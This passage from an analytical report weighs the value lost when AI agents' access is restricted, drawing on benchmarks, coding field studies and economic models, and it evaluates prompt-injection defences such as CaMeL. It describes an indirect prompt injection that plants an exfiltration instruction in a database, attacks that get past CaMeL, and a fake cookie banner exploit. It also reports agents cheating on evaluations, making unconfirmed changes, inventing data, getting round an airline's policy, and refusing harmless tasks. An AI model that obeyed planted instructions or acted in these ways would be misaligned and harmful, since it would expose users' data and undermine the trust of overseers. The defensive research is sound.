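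Other models can also serve as tools. In an internal Anthropic search test, a lead model delegated all its searching to several copies of Sonnet 4.5 and combined what they found. The system scored 85.4% with Opus 4.5 as the lead model and 66.5% with Sonnet 4.5. The helpers were identical, so the 18.9-point difference came from how well the lead model divided the work and judged the results.

### Tasks that require access

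The table compares several generations of Claude on four benchmarks that require access: WebArena, a version of OSWorld, MCP-Atlas, and the telecom part of τ²-bench. MCP-Atlas tests tasks that involve several connected services. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the model helps simulated customers with technical faults.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.1 (%) | Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
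| OSWorld-Verified | 44.4 | 61.4 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| WebArena | – | 58.5 | 65.3 | 68.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | 40.9 | 43.8 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 71.5 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

Anthropic reports the figures for both Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6. If all use of the computer had been forbidden, Opus 4.1 would have completed 44 fewer OSWorld tasks per 100, and Opus 4.6 would have completed 73 fewer. The one decline, on MCP-Atlas, seems to be due to the effort setting, because Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort.

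Rising scores on such benchmarks don't show that access itself has become more useful. But withholding access still causes a real loss, because the tasks go undone unless a person or another system does them.

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 shows how the pattern differs by task type. The gain from tools was only 0.3 points larger for Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, and it was 4.6 points smaller on Chartography and 5.2 points smaller on GDP.pdf. But the score on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, rose from 55.7% to 70.6%. The score on FrontierBench's command-line tasks roughly doubled, from 21.1% to 43.3%, in outside test runs cited by Anthropic.

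Scores on the two OSWorld benchmarks can't be compared directly, because OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks and allows 500 steps instead of 100. Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on the older benchmark and Opus 4.8 scored 55.7% on OSWorld 2.0, which doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

In principle, METR's 50% time horizon can track progress for longer than a percentage score can, because tasks can keep getting longer but a score can't exceed 100%. It also depends entirely on access, since a model that can only write text can't carry out METR's software tasks. But the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are too uncertain to extend the trend. Sol's horizon is about the same as that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 if the runs in which Sol cheated are counted as failures, and about six times as long if those runs are discarded.

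A model's whole score measures its gain from access only if the alternative is no access at all. When the model still has another way to do the task, the trend can reverse, with weaker models gaining more. In Jia and colleagues' test, for example, the models that were worst at using a mouse gained the most from added tool calls.

### When the trend depends on the measure

The three measures change differently as scores rise, even if tools improve every model's odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, a model that scores 10% without tools gains 3.5 points, one that scores 50% gains 8.3, and one that scores 90% gains 2.6. The share of errors removed, however, rises from 4% to 17% to 26%. The same effect could therefore suggest that middling models benefit most when measured only in points, or that stronger models use tools better when measured only by errors removed.

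Whether the stronger model gains more on Chartography depends on the measure. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, the gain fell from 58.0 to 49.2 points and the odds ratio from 14.6 to 10.2, but the share of errors removed rose from 70% to 77%. The measures also conflict in Lou and colleagues' test of agents with website APIs. GPT-5 nano gained 12.4 points and GPT-5 gained 13.4, which suggests little difference. Access removed a larger share of GPT-5's errors (21%, against 14% for nano), but nano had the higher odds ratio (2.6 against 1.7).

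The best measure depends on the question. Percentage points count the tasks lost under a restriction, so they come closest to measuring forgone value if the tasks are worth about the same. The share of errors removed is more useful for judging how many of the problems a model fails without tools can be solved with them. Odds ratios make it easier to compare models with different starting points, but they can be huge when a model almost never succeeds without tools. In Bellam's study, Qwen3 0.6B has an odds ratio of 5.9, although tools let it solve only about 6 more tasks per hundred.

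No measure of gain fully corrects for a ceiling on scores. On the AIME mathematics competition, Python added 7.2 points to Opus 4.5's score, but Opus 4.6 scored 99.8% unaided and could gain at most 0.2 points. On GDP.pdf, all three models scored between 84.8% and 87.3% with tools, so its practical ceiling may be lower. If some of the experts' criteria are nearly impossible to meet, the model that scores highest without tools will almost inevitably gain the least from them.

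Faults in a benchmark can also hide a trend. In the airline part of τ²-bench, customers ask for changes that the airline's policy forbids, and refusal is graded as the correct response. Opus 4.5 found legitimate-looking ways round the policy, such as upgrading a ticket to a class that allows changes and then changing the flight, and these were graded as failures. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 scored 70.0% and 70.1% on the original version, and 77.4% and 87.8% after it corrected this and other faults.

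Noise also produces a negative trend, even if none exists, when the score without tools is used to measure a model's strength. A model that gets lucky in the run without tools looks stronger, and its gain looks smaller because the lucky score is subtracted to calculate it. Averaging several runs reduces this effect, and ranking models by something independent of the test removes it. Bellam's ranking by number of parameters is independent in this way, which is one reason to trust that trend more than the one on GDP.pdf.

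Only a few of the trends hold under all three measures, and they don't show that stronger models consistently gain more or less. Opus 4.6 gained more than Opus 4.5 from cropping images on both FigQA and CharXiv. But on GDP.pdf, the gain fell as the score without tools rose, and in Bellam's main harness the 32B Qwen model gained less than every smaller one.

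## What is access worth outside benchmarks, and does that value grow?

Ordinary work differs from benchmarks in that some tasks are worth far more than others, and the user can often act when the model can't. Estimating how much value a restriction removes therefore requires evidence from workplaces. Most of that evidence comes from programmers and companies that switched from models that give advice to models that act.

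### When forgone value grows

Let V(c, open) be the value that a model of capability c produces with full access, and V(c, restricted) the value it produces under a restriction, both after subtracting running costs and the cost of the model's mistakes. Forgone value is then

F(c) = V(c, open) − V(c, restricted).

Better models usually raise both terms, so F can go either way. For a weaker model c₁ and a stronger model c₂, it grows only if

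V(c₂, open) − V(c₁, open) > V(c₂, restricted) − V(c₁, restricted).

The inequality holds when an improvement in the model is worth more with access than without it. Economists call two things complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. If capability and access are complements, each new model increases the value lost to a given restriction. If the inequality is reversed, they are substitutes, and that loss shrinks even while the model with full access keeps improving.

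Checking the inequality requires measuring an old and a new model, each with and without access. Field studies rarely have more than two of these four measurements. For example, comparing programmers who used a chatbot in 2023 with programmers who used an agent in 2026 gives V(c₂, open) − V(c₁, restricted). That difference combines the effects of a better model and wider access, and the comparison can't separate them.

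### The human relay

A restriction rarely eliminates a model's value, because a person can act as a human relay, carrying out the model's advice. If a model can't change a computer's settings, its user can still follow its instructions to open the right menu and change them. Many programmers worked this way before coding agents existed, copying a chatbot's code into their own files, running it and pasting back any error message.

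How much a relay recovers depends largely on the number of steps. In Koplow and colleagues' puzzles, the larger model often needed to run only one program, which a person could do by hand in a minute. In Jia and colleagues' desktop tests, o3 took about 32 steps per task even when it had tools. A person who had to follow 32 instructions and report back after each one would probably rather do the task alone.

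The closest we have to a measurement of what a relay costs in time and money comes from Perplexity, which sells a search product that answers questions and an agent, Computer, that carries out tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) matches sessions in the two products that people opened with nearly the same query, and treats them as attempts at the same task. It estimates that a task takes 269 minutes for a person with search alone and 36 minutes with Computer, at a 94% lower cost.

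At face value, the person with search takes about 7.5 times as long as the agent and costs about 17 times as much. The share of value lost to a restriction depends on what the task is worth. Suppose the work costs $200 through a relay and $12 with an agent. A task worth $1,000 then nets $800 through the relay and $988 with the agent, so the relay recovers 81% of the agent's net value. A task worth $150 isn't worth doing through the relay, so the relay recovers nothing. A restriction therefore takes the largest share of value from low-value, frequent tasks.

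The estimates rest on Perplexity's own product data, and the two products differ in more than the power to act. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. A model that could only give advice, but could think for 26 minutes first, might save a person much more time than Search did, so the estimates may overstate the value of the power to act. They may also understate it, because Yang and colleagues found that people brought Computer some kinds of work that the same people almost never brought to Search. Matched tasks leave this work out, and a relay can't recover its value if nobody attempts it.

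### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people want 100 tasks done, each worth one unit, and half are access-optional and half are access-required. As models improve, the gain from access on the access-optional tasks falls from 15 percentage points to 5, while the success rate with access on the access-required tasks rises from 20% to 80%.

| Forgone value (units) | Weaker model | Stronger model | Change |
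|---|---|---|---|
| Access-optional half | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Access-required half, no relay | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Total, no relay | 17.5 | 42.5 | +25 |
| Total, relay recovers 90% of the access-required half | 8.5 | 6.5 | −2 |

Without a relay, the restriction costs more than twice as much once the stronger model arrives. With a relay that recovers 90% of the access-required value, after paying for the person's time, the restriction gets slightly cheaper. If r is the share that the relay recovers, the change in forgone value is

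−5 + 30(1 − r),

which is zero when r is 5/6, or about 83%. Below that, forgone value grows with capability, and above it, forgone value shrinks.

Whether forgone value grows depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the relay. If 20 of the 100 tasks required access, forgone value would grow only if the relay recovered less than a third of those tasks' value. If 80 did, it would grow as long as the relay recovered less than about 96%.

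The example's least realistic assumption may be that r stays fixed. Stronger models take on longer jobs, which leave more steps for a person to carry out. If r fell from 95% with the weaker model to 85% with the stronger one, forgone value would rise from 8 to 8.5 units, even though both shares are above 83%. But a stronger model may also give clearer instructions and waste fewer steps, which would raise r. No field study has measured how r changes with capability, so it is unknown whether forgone value rises or falls as models improve in jobs where a relay is practical.

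### More code, fewer extra releases

The richest field evidence comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types, but can't run or change anything. Supervised agents search a project, edit its files and run its tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take on a whole task, work on a remote machine and return a proposed change. Developers who move from autocomplete to agents are therefore, roughly, moving from a model that only gives advice to one that has access to an environment.

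The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how far each differed from their own earlier average. The table gives the differences 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of related changes, a pull request proposes changes for others to review, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

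| Tool | Lines of code (%) | Commits (%) | Pull requests (%) | Projects worked on (%) | Releases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228 | +36 | +11 | +14 | +10 |
| Supervised agents | +741 | +109 | +66 | +26 | +20 |
| Autonomous agents (their own work only) | +658 | +34 | +72 | +14 | – |

The paper's headline finding is that coding activity rose by as much as 180% while releases rose by 30%. These totals come from adding up the commits and releases columns, which don't cover the same tools. The 180% includes autonomous agents, but the 30% excludes them because they couldn't publish a release themselves and the researchers couldn't isolate their contribution. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140%, still several times the rise in releases.

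Part of the rise in commits may be due to timing, since people often pick up a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, but rose 23% after they adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so timing probably accounts for at most 23 points, which leaves most of the 109% rise for supervised agents.

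The effect on releases is less certain. It was 29% for Claude Code, but close to zero for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex. This may be because the people who chose Claude Code, which mostly runs from a command line, were more expert programmers.

Even releases may overstate the value. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in use of new apps during the apps' first three months. But the marketplaces don't include software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

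### How human stages limit what access is worth

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop from code to releases with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model's elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, and adding more of only one doesn't raise output. The paper's results are consistent with a σ of about 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for scarce reviewers.

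Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how heavily a stage relies on the one before it. A 1% rise in the earlier stage's output raises the later stage's by θ%. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

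Access to one stage of a job therefore has a bounded value, however strong the language model becomes, as long as people still do the later stages and can't do them faster. This weakens the case that restricting access forgoes ever more value, but it also shows that pressure to grant access would move to later stages. In the same model, an equal boost to a stage nearer the finished product raises final output more, because it passes through fewer human stages. Once code is plentiful, a company gains little from a language model that only writes more of it, and much more from one that is also allowed to review, merge and publish it.

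The estimate of σ assumes that the drop reflects a human bottleneck. But AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job, so some of the very large rise in lines of code was probably not extra output that a later stage could lose.

### Better models or wider access?

Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, so the tool stayed roughly constant while the model changed. Claude Code's effect on these developers' commits declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. Early adopters of autocomplete in 2022 showed no such rise, and the model behind autocomplete didn't change over that period. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than developers learning to use the agents, caused most of the growth in the agents'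 effect.

This is good evidence that V(c, open) rises with capability. It doesn't show that F rises, because developers who could only copy advice out of a chat window would also have got better advice from Opus 4.5, and nobody measured how much that would have added.

The study also shows that new adoptions of Codex jumped in early June 2025, just as OpenAI let the agent use the internet. The jump could easily have come from a larger pool of customers rather than from demand for internet access, especially as that access was off by default. On the day it introduced internet access, OpenAI also opened Codex to ChatGPT Plus subscribers (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). Plus costs $20 a month, and Codex had previously been limited to the Pro plan (Willison, *Codex agent internet access*, 2025).

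A cleaner change in access happened at Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, which released an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Suproteem Sarkar, an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, studied the change in 2025. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, he compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that didn't, before and after the agent became the default. Weekly merges of code rose by 39%. LeadDev reports no significant rise in the share of changes that developers soon had to undo, which suggests the extra code wasn't obviously worse.

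Developers at the organisations with Cursor could already use its other AI features, so the 39% comes closer than most field results to measuring the value of letting a model act rather than only advise. It doesn't isolate the effect of access, because a default changes what people try first rather than what they are allowed to do, and some of the developers had already been using the agent for months. The comparison group was also small, at eight organisations, and Cursor has an interest in the result, which Schulz presents on the company's own site. Most importantly, a single measurement at one level of capability can't show whether the value of access grows as models improve.

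*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period but separates the causes less well. It follows 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that merged pull requests per engineer should double within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so its results are probably near the top of what other firms could expect.

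Output per engineer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they first used an AI tool and kept rising as they used it more. At most a fifth of the total increase came from working more days. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gains were mostly in newer projects, with very little change in old ones.

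None of these results isolate the effect of access. He and colleagues counted developers as adopters once they had used either Cursor or Claude Code, and the company moved from one to the other around the time of two major model releases. The records also don't include which model each developer used, and the gains under successive models were too similar to tell apart.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the growing gains mainly to better models, while He and colleagues attribute them mainly to accumulated use. Models improved and use accumulated over the same months, so the two effects are hard to separate. He and colleagues still found output 1.5 times as high after controlling strictly for the calendar month, so a change that reached everyone at once can't explain the whole gain. But developers chose how heavily to use the tools, and those with the most suitable work may have used them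 most. If practice matters a lot, a company that restricts access also loses the experience its staff would have gained, and the full loss would appear only months later.

### Agents at scale, profits unchanged

If wider access were already very valuable, companies' accounts should eventually show it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's yearly survey, which covered 1,719 people at companies of all sizes in May and June. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

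Over the same year, the share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The value of AI could still have grown, because a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% to 4% of profit would count the same in both years. But the share who credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its value significant was also unchanged from 2025, at about 6%.

Respondents in that 6% were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. But there were only 92 of them, and they were also about three times as likely to have redesigned how work gets done, so the agents may not be what made the difference. About a third of all respondents said their company had decided not to buy some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. App-store figures would not include the value of software built this way.

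McKinsey asked about chatbots and agents separately, but didn't ask how much more agents had added to profit than chatbots would have. The survey therefore shows that large companies increasingly want systems that act, and that most of them can't yet identify a profit from AI of any kind. These findings are compatible if companies expect the value to come later or fear falling behind competitors that grant more access.

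One in five respondents said that operating costs had led their company to limit its use of AI. These companies would miss some of the value of agents even if they granted them every permission, because of what agents cost to run.

### Systems that act against systems that advise

The argument that economic pressure will wear down restrictions is older than useful language models. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen considered a proposal to keep AI safe by limiting it to predictions and recommendations, while humans approve and carry out every action. He gave two reasons to expect such systems to lose to systems that act. First, human involvement is slow and expensive, so anyone who removes it gains an advantage. Second, acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to read, which experiments to run and how long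 to think will learn more than one that is given its inputs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that today's companies try to build agents because their users want them.

Branwen's argument about cost fits the field evidence fairly well. Perplexity's users finished matched tasks much faster with an agent, and the organisations in Sarkar's study merged more code once the agent became the default. But neither result comes close to showing that firms without agents would be driven out of business. If a 140% rise in commits produces a 30% rise in releases, and those releases attract no more users, a competitor that uses AI only for advice may lose little. The argument is stronger where being faster than rivals decides who wins, as in share trading, because a person who acts on a model's advice a few seconds late may gain nothing from it.

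His argument about intelligence has held up well, but it supports less access than people sometimes infer. Search and code execution improve answers on many tasks, but a system can read web pages and run programs in a sandbox while a person still carries out every action that affects anyone else. Someone could accept the whole argument and still deny a model permission to send an email or publish software.

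A formal version of the pressure argument produces much larger estimates. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive, while in Agent World it can replace them and copy itself. Across many simulations, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large.

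Extreme cases account for much of that multiple. A steady growth advantage of 2.6 points would make an economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years, while in some simulations Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. Sytsma also acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising, because the number of humans limits Tool World's growth by definition but not Agent World's. In this report's terms, the model assumes complementarity rather than testing for it. It also assumes that agents are already safe, which removes the main reason for restricting them.

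One of Sytsma's results does agree with the evidence from GitHub. Agent World gained an advantage of 25 points or more in annual growth only when AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, and partial replacement brought much smaller improvements. If the remaining human stages limit the pace of the whole process, most of the value forgone by restricting access would come from handing the last few stages to AI agents. A government or company that wanted to restrict access would then face modest pressure to allow it for a long time, then very strong pressure.

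### Can limited systems keep up?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI doesn't have to take the form of a general agent. He described a future of many AI services, each doing a particular kind of task with limited resources and time. People could combine these services to design, test and improve a product without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own. If he is right, restricting AI to bounded services would sacrifice little usefulness at any level of capability.

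The field studies don't contradict this, because the coding agents in them are fairly close to what Drexler described. GitHub's autonomous agent receives one task, works on a temporary machine, proposes a change and stops. The productivity gains show the value of letting a system act within a task, which Drexler's services may also do, but not the value of letting it choose its own tasks or keep going indefinitely.

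Drexler didn't claim that bounded services would make agents impossible, and the comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking the importance of concerns about agents for granted. The comment itself argues that anyone who can build aligned general AI could easily use the same methods to build misaligned agents, whether or not tools were among the parts. That argument is about what people could build, but whether customers would pay for an agent depends on how much it adds to the services, which nobody has measured.

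Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter limit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions. One part would propose theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate the uncertainty of each answer. Human researchers would decide what to do with the answers and carry out any actions, so the system's value would depend heavily on them.

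That dependence matters less in some fields than in others. If a laboratory experiment takes six months, an extra day for a person to read the system's advice and set up the experiment adds little delay, and r would be close to 100%. In software, where an agent may run a test, read the error and try again within seconds, r would be much lower. Scientist AI is therefore most competitive where physical processes are already the bottleneck. Sytsma's model suggests a limit even there, because a company using Scientist AI would still have only as many researchers as it could hire.

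Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's planned action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. If this worked, agents with open access would do less damage, so V(c, open) would rise and restricting them would forgo more value.

### Do firms have their own reasons to keep humans involved?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that competition pushes firms towards removing humans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes to be good business. In their view, self-driving cars illustrate this, since Waymo's caution helped it succeed while less careful rivals left the market. They also argue that companies adopt technology only as fast as they can reorganise around it, and they expect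 a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

Agents' performance gives some support for this. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares 48 human workers with four agent frameworks on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents were more efficient but did worse work, and some of them made up data or misused their tools. The paper recommends giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving the others to people. A firm that followed this advice would give agents a good deal of access without removing its staff. But better models since 2025 may have changed which steps people need to keep.

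McKinsey's most successful respondents also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They used agents far more than other respondents did, but they were also more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output and to be guarding against unauthorised actions by AI. Firms seem able to combine more access with more oversight, at least when they plan for both.

Evidence on what happens as volume grows is less reassuring. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer's load roughly doubled as AI-written pull requests multiplied. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

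*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tested for the same pattern in more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI had at least one formal review by a person other than the author, a share that held steady. The typical share for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

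Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that human control doesn't require someone to read every change. They count monitoring, automatic limits and audits as control too, and a company may sensibly move its people from line-by-line review to those. But their case for oversight depends on mistakes being costly enough for firms to notice. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo, or in later fixes, even though the company lost much of its human review. Either the reviews had been catching little, or the problems they used to catch take longer than a few months to appear.

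## What do partial restrictions cost, and do they hold under pressure?

Most organisations can give an agent partial access. The agent can work without a network connection, visit only the sites on a list, or read files but not change them. It can also wait for approval before each action, or act without approval but follow rules about what it may do with text from unknown sources. These restrictions differ widely in how much they reduce the agent's usefulness, and some barely reduce it.

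### From no network to approval of every change

Cutting off the network removes search but leaves code execution, so how much performance drops depends on whether the work needs facts that the model lacks. In Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 42 points lower without search. Koplow and colleagues' puzzles need only an interpreter, which works just as well in a sandbox with no connection.

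Restricting a model to a list of permitted sites can improve its performance if the list is good enough. GPT-5, for example, did better with BrowseComp-Plus's fixed collection than with Google. But someone who draws up a list for real work doesn't know in advance which pages the work will need.

Read-only access doesn't lower a model's performance when the task is to answer a question about a set of files, but it prevents the model from completing a task that requires changing them, unless a person makes the changes for it. The average performance loss from read-only access would therefore mostly reflect how many of the tasks required changes.

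*Concordat* (2026) more directly measures the effect of requiring approval for each change. It uses τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers and must get an explicit yes before changing anything on their behalf. The standard agent has this rule in its instructions, while the Concordat agent doesn't receive the tools for making changes until the customer has agreed.

With cooperative customers, each agent passed 44 of 50 tasks and neither broke the rule. When customers pushed for quick action, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while the Concordat agent made none. Task success didn't differ significantly with either model. In 13 runs only the standard agent passed, but in 11 of those it had broken the rule, while the Concordat agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. The benchmark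 counts such runs as successes because it doesn't detect the violations.

The running costs were also similar. With Haiku, the Concordat agent was 7% to 12% cheaper, apparently because the harness sent fewer tool descriptions. With GPT-4.1, it was 11% more expensive because conversations with pushy customers lasted longer. However, the simulated customers answered immediately and for free, whereas approval in an office takes someone's time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

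Finer rules about what an agent may do can reduce its usefulness much more. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions, tested Progent, a system for setting such rules. Progent lowered the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75%, relative to having no limits, on three of the four models measured. It also did not measurably improve security. The researchers had adapted Progent to command-line agents, and they caution that other versions might behave differently.

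### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

Hidden instructions are a problem because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat program, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the planted instruction along with the user's request and may obey it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

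CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a Python program that queries the database, has a quarantined model summarise the result and sends the summary to Julie. An interpreter then runs the program. The quarantined model reads the applicants' data but has no tools.

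The planted line can distort the summary, but it can't add a step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the database. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and can check every tool call against security policies, such as one that forbids emailing private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

The disadvantage is that the agent has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. If a tool's result shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent takes that step, while a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most of the failures. Reading a result is also harder, because the program has to extract a value from output that the privileged model has never seen. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL performed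 reasonably.

### What CaMeL costs, and for which models

The usual test of such defences is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 realistic tasks and 70 tools in settings such as an office workspace and a bank. Peters-Gill and colleagues kept the same tasks but divided the tools among several agents under one coordinator. Without CaMeL, dividing the tools this way changed the average score by less than a point.

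The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks. The last column shows the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded without CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL (%) | CaMeL (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 |
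| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the way CaMeL agents pass text to each other. When one agent sends another text from a web page or database, the second agent treats it as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the attacker's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose a successor, Multi-CaMeL, in which agents send instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it.

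CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by 40 points but GPT-5.5's by only 13, widening GPT-5.5's lead from 8 points to 35. Here, the stronger model lost less under the same restriction, which is the opposite of what the pressure argument would lead us to expect. A plausible reason is that stronger models write better programs and foresee more of what could go wrong.

The trend is encouraging but not entirely consistent. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5 points and GPT-4.1's by 17. It lowered Fable 5's by 21, although Fable 5 had the highest score without CaMeL. In the table above, Fable 5's scores are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

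CaMeL also provides less benefit for stronger models, at least on this benchmark. None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test. Still, a company that looked only at these results would see a 13-point loss in performance and no added protection.

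These figures are for CaMeL without its security policies, which Peters-Gill and colleagues left out because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against a CaMeL agent that used the model MiMo-v2.5 without policies. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the paper says its usefulness collapsed. The paper also reports that a different design, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

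Garby and colleagues also found that a privileged model can defeat CaMeL by working around its restrictions to complete a task. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, which a fixed program shouldn't be able to do. The model wrote a loop that translated each instruction in the file into a tool call. This let the agent complete the task, but it also let an attacker who could edit the file control the agent.

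Stopping every attack means little if the agent rarely completes its tasks, which can happen with small models. *CapLite* (2026) tested defences on 15 small models. With one of them, Granite-4.2-8B, the CaMeL defence stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks even without an attack.

### Planning without seeing the screen

Planning in advance is harder for an agent that controls a whole computer, because the planner can't see which windows are open or where the buttons are. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. The privileged model writes a program full of checks, such as whether a cookie banner is on the screen, and a quarantined model answers each check by looking at the screen. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

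The paper's main claim is that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure comes from 109 OSWorld tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction. With the restriction, Claude solved 56.9% of them at least once in five attempts, but only 28.4% in a single attempt. The lower figure is closer to what users would experience, because an agent working on their computer would usually get one attempt. It may be somewhat too low, because even the unrestricted agent would probably fail some of these tasks on a second try.

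The paper also reports that UI-TARS, a small open model, scored 29.0% on all the tasks with the restriction and 24.4% without it, but the 29.0% allows three attempts. With one attempt, counted the same way, the restricted score is 22.0%. A separate, stronger model also did the planning, so some of the restricted score is due to the planner's ability.

The restricted agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unrestricted one. It was also still vulnerable to a subtler attack, in which a web page could show a fake cookie banner and the agent would click it because its plan already included closing cookie banners.

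Ilia Shumailov is an author of the original CaMeL paper and both of these follow-ups, and he works at a company called AI Sequrity. These ties are a reason to give weight to Garby and colleagues' less favourable results, though they don't make the three papers' results wrong, and the papers include less flattering numbers too.

### Blocking content instead of tools

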